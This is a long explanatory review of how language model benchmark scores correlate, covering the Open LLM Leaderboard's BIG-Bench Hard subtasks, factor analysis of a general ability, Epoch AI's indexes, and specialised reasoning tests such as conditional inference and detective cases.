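| Average of all 19 | 3.561 | 1.473 | 1.156 |

The errors are measured on a transformed score that stretches differences near the guessing rate and near 100%, so errors are easier to compare across a row than down a column.

Both methods that used the other 18 subtasks predicted scores more accurately than model size alone on all 19 subtasks. The structured model's error was more than 90% below the size-only error for penguins, logical deduction and coloured objects, but only about a third lower for Web of Lies and a fifth lower for Sports Understanding. These last two also have the lowest correlation of any pair. A buyer who knows a model's other BBH results can therefore predict its logical deduction score well, but still needs to test it on liar puzzles like those in Web of Lies.

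The structured model's lead over principal components is much less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of 19 subtasks, and a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Temporal Sequences accounts for 70% of the gap between the two averages. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), but still describes the structured model as outperforming principal components in the thesis's discussion. It is safer to conclude that other test results help a great deal and that the choice between these two methods of combining them matters little.

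The test also measures errors in predicted scores, not in rankings. A method could predict scores for the top 20% with a small average error and still rank the wrong model first.

### BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR and MATH question by question

BBH is only one sixth of the leaderboard's score. Hardy and colleagues used about 88 million individual answers, from 4,287 models, to separate what the six benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each. They assumed that the chance of a right answer depends on two abilities:

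P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b))

Here θ₀ is the model's general ability, θₖ is its additional ability on benchmark k, and b is the difficulty of the question. The weights a₀ and aₖ set how much the question depends on each ability. The full set of questions was too large to fit at once, so the researchers drew small samples from each benchmark, repeated the analysis hundreds of times and combined the results. They also estimated how each ability varies with a model's size and the kind of training it received after its initial training.

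The table gives some of the estimated effects, with the reliability of each in brackets. Reliability ranges from 0 to 1, with values near 1 indicating a stable effect. An effect with a reliability near 0 changes so much between samples that its size and sign mean little.

| | General ability | BBH | MuSR | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.05 (0.05) | 0.04 (0.07) | 0.13 (0.18) | −0.08 (0.39) |
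| Instruction tuning, marked by a chat template | −0.22 (0.86) | −0.03 (0.05) | −1.03 (0.47) | 0.29 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) |
| Merging several models | −0.65 (0.89) | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.41 (0.31) | −0.58 (0.80) | −0.79 (0.95) |

Larger models score higher on BBH, MuSR and MATH, and this appears to be because they have much higher general ability. Model size has no clear effect on the parts of performance specific to each benchmark.

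Hardy and colleagues also found no reliable link between BBH and any kind of later training. They conclude that general ability drives the improvements on BBH. Kearns's results suggest another reason why they found nothing specific to BBH. Its subtasks differ so much that a kind of training could help with one and hurt another, and a single BBH factor would show neither effect.

The results for MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, are more surprising. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, was associated with much higher scores specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but lower scores specific to MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest that making models more obedient may slightly weaken this looser kind of reasoning. If that is right, the leaderboard's average is particularly unhelpful here, because the gain on IFEval can hide the loss on MuSR. The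 evidence is still fairly weak, since the MuSR effect has a reliability of only 0.47 and some of the drop could come from the chat template used to format prompts rather than from poorer reasoning. The paper's text also describes a small negative effect of model size on MuSR, but its table of estimates shows a small positive one with a reliability of 0.07, so it is best to assume no clear effect in either direction.

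MuSR is also a noisy test. When Hardy and colleagues treated each benchmark as a separate scale, using a small sample of questions from each, the reliability of models' scores was 0.83 for MATH, 0.62 for BBH and 0.32 for MuSR. By the Spearman–Brown formula, MuSR would need about ten times as many questions as MATH to be equally reliable. The full MuSR has hundreds of questions, which makes its scores more reliable, but noise probably still explains part of any weak correlation with it.

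MATH differs from both. Its specific part responded to several kinds of training, with reliabilities around 0.8 or higher. Instruction tuning was associated with higher scores and merging with lower ones. Hardy and colleagues attribute the clearer pattern to a clearer task, since MATH tests only mathematical problem-solving while BBH mixes many skills. A buyer who cares about mathematics therefore has good reason to check the MATH score and how a model was trained, as well as the average.

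The study also compared the official ranking with a ranking by general ability. Over all models the two were similar (ρ = 0.86, τ = 0.66) and put 83% of pairs of models in the same order. About 90% of the models in the official top tenth were also in the top tenth by general ability, but only one of the about 43 models in the official top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

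Hardy and colleagues take this as a sign that the highest ranks depend heavily on noise and on circumstances unrelated to ability. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new ranking is also imperfect. Their estimates of general ability also use a model's size and type of training, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical of similar models, so an exceptional small model would lose places. The comparison shows that the top 1% is fragile, but not which list is better.

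### How many independent models are there?

Kearns notes that with 4,395 models, even the ρ of 0.11 between sports and lies is statistically significant. But that calculation counts every model as separate evidence, although many are versions of the same base model. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) trained 60 variants and tested them on general knowledge and school mathematics, which gives an idea of how similar such versions are. For variants of the same base with similar scores, the median correlation was between 0.52 and 0.58 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It was 0.81 after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The training method made more difference than the choice of base model.

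Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in groups. If results within groups of m models correlate at ρ, then n models contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that the 4,395 models came in families of 40 with a correlation of 0.55. They would then be worth only about 196 independent models. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.64 would widen from 0.62–0.66 to 0.55–0.72, and a correlation of 0.11 would no longer be clearly different from zero. Strictly, the formula applies to averages and the real families vary in size, so 196 is not an estimate for the leaderboard. But the average of 0.64 would survive even a drastic correction of this kind, while the weakest correlations might not.

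Related models can also distort a correlation, because a base model with hundreds of variants counts hundreds of times. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Kearns reviews, removed near-duplicates from the March 2024 leaderboard, cutting 3,862 models to 591. The average correlation between tests was still 0.73. That figure is Pearson's r for other benchmarks, so it can't be compared directly with Kearns's 0.64, but it makes it unlikely that near-duplicates alone explain the correlations.

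Hardy and colleagues deal with the problem differently, using a regression that allows for similarities between models from the same contributor. This is sensible, since differences between contributors account for about 9% of the variation in scores and differences between architectures for only 4%. But if two people fine-tune the same base model, the regression still treats the results as unrelated apart from size and type of training.

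Family history can help someone choose a model. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) looked at leaderboard models that shared a base and a parameter count, so size could not distinguish them. Averaging the scores of a model's relatives gave predictions that correlated at 0.37 with actual overall performance. A more elaborate method, which combined family history with results on a sample of 1,000 questions, reached a correlation of 0.72.

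The details match what Hardy and colleagues found. Averaging the scores of a model's relatives predicted its IFEval score poorly, with a correlation of only 0.18, while the elaborate method reached 0.70. On MuSR and on GPQA, which tests expert science questions, the simple average did better than the elaborate method. Fine-tuning seems to change how well a model follows instructions more than it changes these kinds of reasoning, which variants largely inherit from their parents. Anyone comparing two fine-tuned versions of one model for a reasoning task should therefore be wary of a lead that comes mostly from IFEval.

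### Multiple choice, and models from before spring 2025

All 19 subtasks in the thesis are multiple choice, and Kearns warns that the results may not carry over to questions with open answers. The scoring software also records only the option that a model rates most probable, so the model never writes out its reasoning. Some models that scored close to 50% on Web of Lies might have solved it easily if they had been able to work through it one statement at a time. The weak links between Web of Lies and other tasks could therefore reflect the lack of written reasoning as much as a separate ability for deduction.

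This matters more now than when the leaderboard was running, because developers have since trained many open-weight models to reason at length before answering. Hardly any of the models that people choose between at the end of 2026 existed when submissions closed in March 2025. Longer reasoning could make scores on the subtasks more closely related, by helping models with every puzzle that has several steps. It could also weaken the relationship, because it should help much more with liar puzzles than with knowing which teams play in the Western Conference. The leaderboard's data cannot settle which has happened. The obvious way to find out would be to repeat Kearns's analysis on current models, with written reasoning allowed.

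## Does one general ability explain why benchmarks agree?

Language models tend to rank in a similar order on tests as different as counting and sarcasm detection, and model size explains only part of the similarity. Another possible explanation is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. If the factor reflects a real ability, a leaderboard that measures it well should also predict accuracy on kinds of puzzle that no leaderboard has included. If it only reflects developers training their models for everything that benchmarks commonly test, the prediction could fail on unusual puzzles.

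Most research on this question, unlike Kearns's thesis, mixes open-weight and closed models, so its results apply to open-weight models only if both kinds behave alike.

### Components and factors in a small table

Suppose eight models take two reasoning tests and two knowledge tests.

| Model | Deduction | Object tracking | History | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
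| C | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| F | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| G | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| H | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The two reasoning tests have a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with each other, and so do the two knowledge tests. The correlation between either reasoning test and either knowledge test is 0.50.

Principal component analysis first puts all the tests on the same scale. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each sum is a component, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. Here they are 2.83, 0.83, 0.17 and 0.17.

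The largest component gives all four tests equal weight, so it ranks the models in the same order as a plain average. It accounts for 2.83/4, or 71%, of the variance. The second component, reasoning minus knowledge, accounts for 21%. It matters because models with the same average can differ in reasoning. Models E and H both average 40, but E scores 50 on deduction and H scores 30.

If every test has the same average correlation r with the others, and there are p tests, then

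share of the largest component = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

In the example, r is 0.61, which gives the 71%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, so it can't explain that correlation.

Factor analysis goes a step further and assumes that hidden abilities produce the scores:

score on test j = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + eⱼ

Each f is a factor, each λ is a loading (how strongly the test depends on that factor), and eⱼ is the part specific to the test, including noise. With only one factor, the correlation between two tests would equal the product of their loadings. The four tests in the example are in symmetrical positions, so their loadings would be equal, and the square of that shared loading would have to be both 0.83 and 0.50. This is impossible, so the table requires two factors. The general factor then accounts for two thirds of the total variance,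 the contrast between reasoning and knowledge for one sixth, and the parts specific to single tests for the last sixth.

The general factor accounts for 80% of the variance that the tests share. The same small table therefore gives a "general" share of 71%, 67% or 80%, depending on the method and the denominator. Published figures vary for the same reasons, so a ten-point gap between two studies may not reflect a real difference.

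Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps those with eigenvalues above 1. In the example it keeps only one, even though the difference between reasoning and knowledge is real. Parallel analysis keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalues from random data of the same shape. With few models, random data produce large eigenvalues, so this rule can be stricter than Kaiser's. A study that retains one factor has found no second factor large enough to keep, but there may still be smaller abilities that matter a great deal to someone choosing between E and H.

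### Three studies from 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Most of the models were closed, from companies such as OpenAI and Cohere, but a few, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, were open-weight. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

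This seems to be only weak evidence against a single ability, because 29 models are very few for 27 tasks and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly. One standard index of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The three factors also correlated with one another, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general ability could still underlie them.

The reasoning factor reflected some kinds of reasoning more than others. Arithmetic word problems loaded on it at 0.96, but the two deduction tasks loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28, and a Bayesian analysis of the same data grouped both with comprehension. Burnell and colleagues suspect that the factor mainly represents complex inductive reasoning. At least for those early models, a good score in mathematics was weak evidence of skill at deduction.

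In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed a much larger sample of 591 open-weight models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. They chose twelve tests to represent four abilities familiar from research on human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and subject knowledge. The four-ability model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. They settled on a model with a general factor that explained 66% of the total variance and a weaker factor shared by the reading and knowledge tests.

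According to Ilić and Gignac, the general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test scores, and human tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, compared with 0.73 for the models. The difference is probably smaller than it looks. Nine of the models' twelve tests are parts of one benchmark, MMLU, and none tests spatial ability. They acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the factor. Many of the tests are also far too long for a person to complete, which reduces noise and so raises the correlations. Among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63.

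The tests' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Even a leaderboard that measured the general factor perfectly would correlate with each test only as strongly as that test's loading. Assuming roughly normal scores, it would put about 91% of model pairs in the right order on the test with the highest loading, a set of mathematics questions, and about 72% on the test with the lowest.

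The study also shows that a benchmark's label can be a poor guide to which other benchmarks it correlates with. Ilić and Gignac classed both HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and a set of elementary mathematics problems as reasoning tests, but the two correlated at only 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as a reading test.

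Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, cared less about what the components mean than about what they can predict. They took 77 open-weight base models from 21 families and eight common benchmarks. The first component held nearly 80% of the variance and weighted all the benchmarks positively. The next two, which emphasised mathematics with code and programming alone, brought the total to about 97%. To predict a new task, they fitted

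transformed score on the task = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's scores on the three components and the transformation undoes an S-shaped curve. With weights fitted on models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks closely, so this test went beyond open-weight models. Programming turned out to drive performance on those tasks.

A leaderboard that uses a plain average fixes the weights in advance, whereas Ruan and colleagues fitted separate weights for each task. Their success shows that a few standard benchmarks contain a good deal of information about a new task, but the average of those benchmarks may not contain the same information, even when the first component accounts for 80% of the variance.

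More recent studies also find a dominant factor, and they too disagree about what other factors there are, if any. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, and parallel analysis retained no other factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the largest factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis retained up to three factors.

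### Epoch AI's correlations

Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between 15 benchmarks on which recent open-weight and closed models still differ, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's data page also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and swaps the two category figures once, but Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* confirms that there were 15 benchmarks and that the higher figure is for pairs in the same category.

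If scores are roughly normal, two benchmarks from the same category rank about 80% of model pairs in the same order, and two from different categories about 75%. Choosing a benchmark from the same broad category as the task of interest therefore helps surprisingly little. But the categories are coarse, and individual tests can differ greatly from the category averages.

The correlations also rest on little data, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. A wide spread of release dates can make benchmarks agree more. The models with results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two correctly. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other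 benchmarks. Epoch points out this bias.

Epoch's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with these benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. The index includes all of them, but for a typical benchmark this overlap probably inflates the correlation only a little. If 15 benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.73, each would correlate with the average of all 15 at 0.86 and with the average of the other 14 at 0.84. The inflation could be larger for models with only four results, since each result then has a large effect on the model's index score.

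The median correlation of 0.90 means that an index and one of its component benchmarks rank about 86% of model pairs in the same order. At the low end of the range, a correlation of 0.46 means they agree on only about 66% of pairs, so even a broad index can be a poor predictor of results on a benchmark it includes.

### One deep ability or many that rise together?

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases. The largest component explained about half the variance, and its main benchmarks all had positive and fairly even weights, from 0.19 to 0.30.

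Half is well below the 80% in Ruan and colleagues' data. Assuming equal correlations between benchmarks, it implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 across dozens of them, close to the figure for human tests. The share is probably lower partly because the tasks are more varied, including computer use, video and a factory-building game as well as question answering. The estimated scores add some uncertainty, because filling gaps from similar cases tends to make the data look more orderly than they are.

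The next component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. All ten are closed models, so this component is not evidence that each open-weight developer's models also share characteristic strengths and weaknesses, though they may well do so.

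Such a profile can also appear in one model's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates these scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty from the general index and re-estimating only the model's capability from benchmarks in one field. A model needs just two benchmarks in a field to get a score, so a gap of a few points between fields may be noise.

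Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers must work on each separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once. Burnham notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

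Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence in 1904 to explain why scores on mental tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that overlap between the tests could produce the same pattern (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Suppose there are many small, unrelated abilities and each test draws equally on a random 73% of them. Two tests then have 0.73 × 0.73 of all the abilities in common. Dividing by 0.73, the share that each test uses, gives an expected correlation of 0.73, which equals Epoch's median even though the example assumes no general ability.

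If one general ability explains why benchmarks agree, someone choosing a model can expect a leaderboard to predict results on a new kind of logic puzzle about as well as on a popular one. If benchmarks agree because of what developers chose to train for, the leaderboard should predict results on the new puzzle that well only if developers happen to have trained for something similar.

Burnham suggests checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual still correlates with the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. The benchmarks people notice are also not a fair sample of unusual tasks, because those on which the top models do badly attract the most attention.

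A more direct check would be to train a model on one ability and see whether the others improve. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with open-weight models. The existing evidence is mixed. Instruction-tuned models on the Open LLM Leaderboard improved a lot at following instructions but seem to have got slightly worse on MuSR's stories, which fits the contingent reading. But a single dominant factor remains even after researchers give every model the same fine-tuning before each test, which fits the deep reading better.

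Burnham treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though this could also happen in a deep world if such training improved other abilities too. A mixture of the two worlds seems most likely. The Claude models were still strong at mathematics compared with models from a few years earlier, so their specialisation shows up as a smaller component within a large shared improvement.

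### A test on the models of 2026

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether several factors predict results on a benchmark better than one overall score does. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of its 548 entries, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks Zhu chose. Each entry is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. The sample includes open-weight and closed models.

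Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic: GDPval, which tests professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test customer-service agents. The other eight test academic knowledge, science, coding, long documents and instruction following. Their average Spearman correlation was 0.79.

The largest principal component explained 79% of the total variance. Parallel analysis kept one factor, because the first eigenvalue was above its random-data threshold (9.53 against 1.79) and the second was below (0.91 against 1.57). Zhu also extracted three factors, because a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition. In the three-factor solution, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

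This share depends heavily on how one calculates it. It was 90.2% after Zhu reduced the data to one entry per model, which left 89 models, and 94.5% with ranks instead of scores. One factor dominates in every version, but the exact figure of 74.5% deserves little weight.

#### Release dates

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so much of the general factor could simply be progress over time. A curve based on release date alone explained 50.5% of the variation in the factor. Zhu then adjusted every benchmark for date, much as Kearns had adjusted for model size:

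score on benchmark j = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼ × release date + residual

The largest factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% when Zhu repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. This 14.9-point drop was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set before seeing the data, so Zhu reports the test as failed. The 95% interval for the drop is wide, from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so this result means much the same as a narrow pass would have. With one entry per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

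The adjustment also removes real improvement, since later models have better data and training. It is most useful to a buyer comparing models released within the same few months. Benchmarks already agree less on those models, because none has a large advantage from being newer.

#### Leaving out one benchmark

Zhu's prediction test works as follows:

1. Choose one economic benchmark as the target and remove it from the data.
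2. Split the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Estimate three factors from the other eleven benchmarks, using only the remaining four groups.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the target from the factors, and apply it to the group set aside.
5. Repeat for every group and every target, and compare the errors with those from a formula that uses only the average of the eleven benchmarks.

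The average in the last step is essentially a small leaderboard. The table shows how much of the variation in the targets each set of predictors explained, with the best-fitting method for each.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 80% |

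The average alone predicted scores well, explaining 77% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.88). The three factors reduced the mean squared error by a further 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Scores have a variance of 1 here, so the error fell from about 0.23 to 0.19, or by roughly a sixth. The improvement was clear for three of the four targets and uncertain for τ²-Bench, and its size was about the same with one entry per model. Zhu found an average gain of 0.048 on the eight other benchmarks, with improvements on seven, but calculated no intervals for them.

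These results come from ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while keeping the weights small. A similar linear method, the elastic net, gave a gain of 0.036. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors instead increased the squared error on all four targets, by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting.

The reversal probably occurred because the tree methods work poorly with so few language models. They predicted worse than ridge regression even from the average alone, and worse still from three inputs. But Zhu's plan did not specify which method to use, and the conclusion depends on preferring the one that fitted best. The conclusion would be more convincing if ridge regression, chosen beforehand, gave the same answer on a new snapshot of the leaderboard.

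The largest factor alone explained only 11% of the variation, far less than the average of the eleven benchmarks did. Zhu reports that the direction of this factor was poorly determined, so the result is no reason to reject a general ability. But it does mean that the gain of 0.037 is over an average score rather than a well-measured general factor.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three, as well as Terminal-Bench Hard, which is very similar to one of the targets. Zhu did not try to predict all four economic benchmarks from the other eight alone. A logic puzzle with no similar benchmark on the leaderboard would be harder to predict, and none of the twelve benchmarks is a narrow test of deduction.

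Zhu's three factors suggest where an average score would lose the most information. After the adjustment for date, one factor mainly represented agentic work, one academic knowledge, and one hard reasoning in physics. The physics benchmark CritPt loaded at 0.99 on the physics factor and at almost zero on the other two. A single index would blur this kind of difference, although the three-factor solution is exploratory and the other two factors still correlated at about 0.7 with the physics factor.

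One result is specifically about open-weight models. Zhu found that once a model's factor scores were known, knowing whether its weights were open added almost nothing to predictions of its GDPval performance. This mildly supports applying results from samples of both open and closed models to open-weight models, at least for professional tasks like those in GDPval.

### Has the general factor weakened?

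Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest when every developer improved models the same way, by training larger ones on more text, and has since declined as models specialised. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only about ten are open-weight, and fewer than half of the possible scores are available. For four benchmarks, on general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and code, the first component changed as follows.

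| Release period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is nearly worthless as evidence. Four models can produce at most three components, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer treats the figure as descriptive for a similar reason.

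The earlier decline is clearer on five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. Krakauer calls this a real divergence between models, because progress over time can't explain much within six months or a year. But each period has only seven models with all five scores. A share of 77% implies an average correlation of about 0.71, and the 95% interval for a correlation of that size between two benchmarks would run from −0.09 to 0.95. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so a narrower spread of scores on the easier tests could have lowered the correlations even if models had not specialised.

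Krakauer's adjustment for release date is somewhat more reliable because it uses all 19 models with complete scores. After the adjustment, the largest component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, and remained highly significant. Zhu found a change in the same direction with newer models and different benchmarks. In both studies, shared progress inflates the general factor, but a large factor remains after that progress is removed.

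After removing the largest component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics and expert science questions were still positively correlated (r = 0.59), as were school arithmetic and code (r = 0.53). Most other pairs were negatively correlated, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs, where a model that is better at one kind of task is worse at another. But much of the negative correlation is a mathematical consequence of removing the component. When a component weights five tests almost equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. With equal variances, the average correlation between the remaining scores must be −1/4, close to the −0.24 Krakauer observed. The two positive correlations are more interesting because they appear despite this constraint.

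Attempts to replace a single score with several eventually run short of data. Epoch's index has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, but most models have results on only a few benchmarks. In August 2026, outside researchers fitted a four-axis version, with separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicted withheld scores better than a single axis did. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the axes changed from one run to the next until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. They also included scores from groups of people. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so some of the advantage of four axes may come from differences between people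 and models rather than among models.

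## Which specialised reasoning tests follow the general rankings, and which do not?

Researchers have compared several specialised reasoning tests directly with general rankings, and the results range from a close match for simple logical inferences to almost none for moral reasoning. Most of these studies cover fewer than 30 models, so each correlation is quite uncertain, and many of the models are closed. The 95% intervals below are Fisher intervals calculated from the reported correlation and the number of models, unless the study gives its own.

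### Inferences with "if", "might" and "must"

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 open-weight and closed models on whether a conclusion follows in one step from one or two premises. The answers are yes or no, so random guessing would score 50%. Suppose that if Mary was at the wedding, Sue was too, and that Sue was not there. It follows that Mary was not there. But if an envelope must have been upstairs or under a bed, it doesn't follow that either it must have been upstairs or it must have been under a bed, because both places remain possible.

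A model could answer some of these correctly from world knowledge, so the researchers also wrote versions with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". Answers to the ordinary and invented versions correlated at 0.85, which suggests the models were mostly responding to the logical form.

Holliday and colleagues found that accuracy on their logical reasoning tests was highly correlated with Chatbot Arena ratings and with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They take this as evidence that logical reasoning predicts general capability. That may be right, but the models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, and larger ones generally did better, so the wide range raises the correlation. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample had only 29 models. A correlation of 0.80, for example, would have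 a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.90.

Even the best models made basic mistakes with "might" and "must" and gave contradictory answers to related inferences, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the leading models are reliable. The Arena could still help someone find a model that made fewer of these mistakes. The study predates most of today's reasoning models, which may well make too few mistakes on such short inferences for the test to rank them.

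### Detective cases

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game whose cases are sold only on paper, so they are unlikely to be in models' training data. A case has an introduction and about 15 locations, each with a short text that may contain clues. The model picks which location to visit next and answers all the case's questions again after every visit. GPT-4.1 grades each answer from 0 to 3 against a rubric. A model's overall score is the average of its final score and its mean score over all stages, so solving the case early raises the score.

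Across 11 cases and 37 questions, the overall score correlated at 0.70 with the Arena and 0.65 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. It correlated at 0.73 and 0.64 with the two versions of ARC-AGI, in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

These figures include only models with results on all five benchmarks. Leelawat and Griffin tested 22 models but don't say how many had all five results. If all 22 did, the interval around 0.70 would be 0.39 to 0.87, and with fewer models it would be wider.

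The Arena's correlation of 0.70 with the detective cases is higher than its other correlations in the same data, which were 0.55 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.51 and 0.47 with ARC-AGI. Perlitz and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison over a fixed cut-off. By that standard, the detective cases follow the Arena unusually well, perhaps because both involve ordinary prose and free-form answers.

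Noise can't explain much of the remaining gap. Leelawat and Griffin put the uncertainty of a single model's score at ±0.17, including both random variation between runs and the small number of questions. Scores have a standard deviation of about 0.58 across models. Together, these figures imply a reliability of roughly 0.9.

The evidence for open-weight models is limited because only four were tested. All four scored in the lower half: DeepSeek V3 (1.17), Llama 4 Maverick (0.99), Llama 4 Scout (0.55) and Mistral 7B (0.44). Five human players averaged 1.43, and GPT-5 scored 2.10. Part of the correlation must come from the gap in scores between the leading closed models and much weaker open-weight models.

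### Matrices, hidden tokens and card sorting

NeuroCognition, the benchmark that *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduces, adapts three tests that psychologists use on people:

- **Matrices.** The model sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last cell missing and has to work out what belongs there. One version uses images with eight answer options, and another uses strings of characters.
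- **Spatial working memory.** Tokens are hidden in boxes. Once the model finds a token, it moves to a box that has not yet held it. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for pointless guesses such as reopening a box known to be empty.
- **Card sorting.** The model matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. A model that needs g guesses to complete a rule earns 5/g for it, and the final score averages this over all the rules.

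In the last two tests, the prompt includes the full history of moves because a language model doesn't retain earlier turns by itself. These tests therefore measure whether a model can use the history rather than retain it.

The tests covered ten models, three of them open-weight. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 (0.50 to 0.97) with their average on 11 general benchmarks. Their scores on the image matrices alone correlated with that average at only 0.09 (−0.57 to 0.68).

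The difference is striking because both cases involve the same models. Averaging makes the overall score less noisy, but the image-matrix scores aren't especially noisy. With 140 items, a typical score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, while the standard deviation across models is about 13 points.

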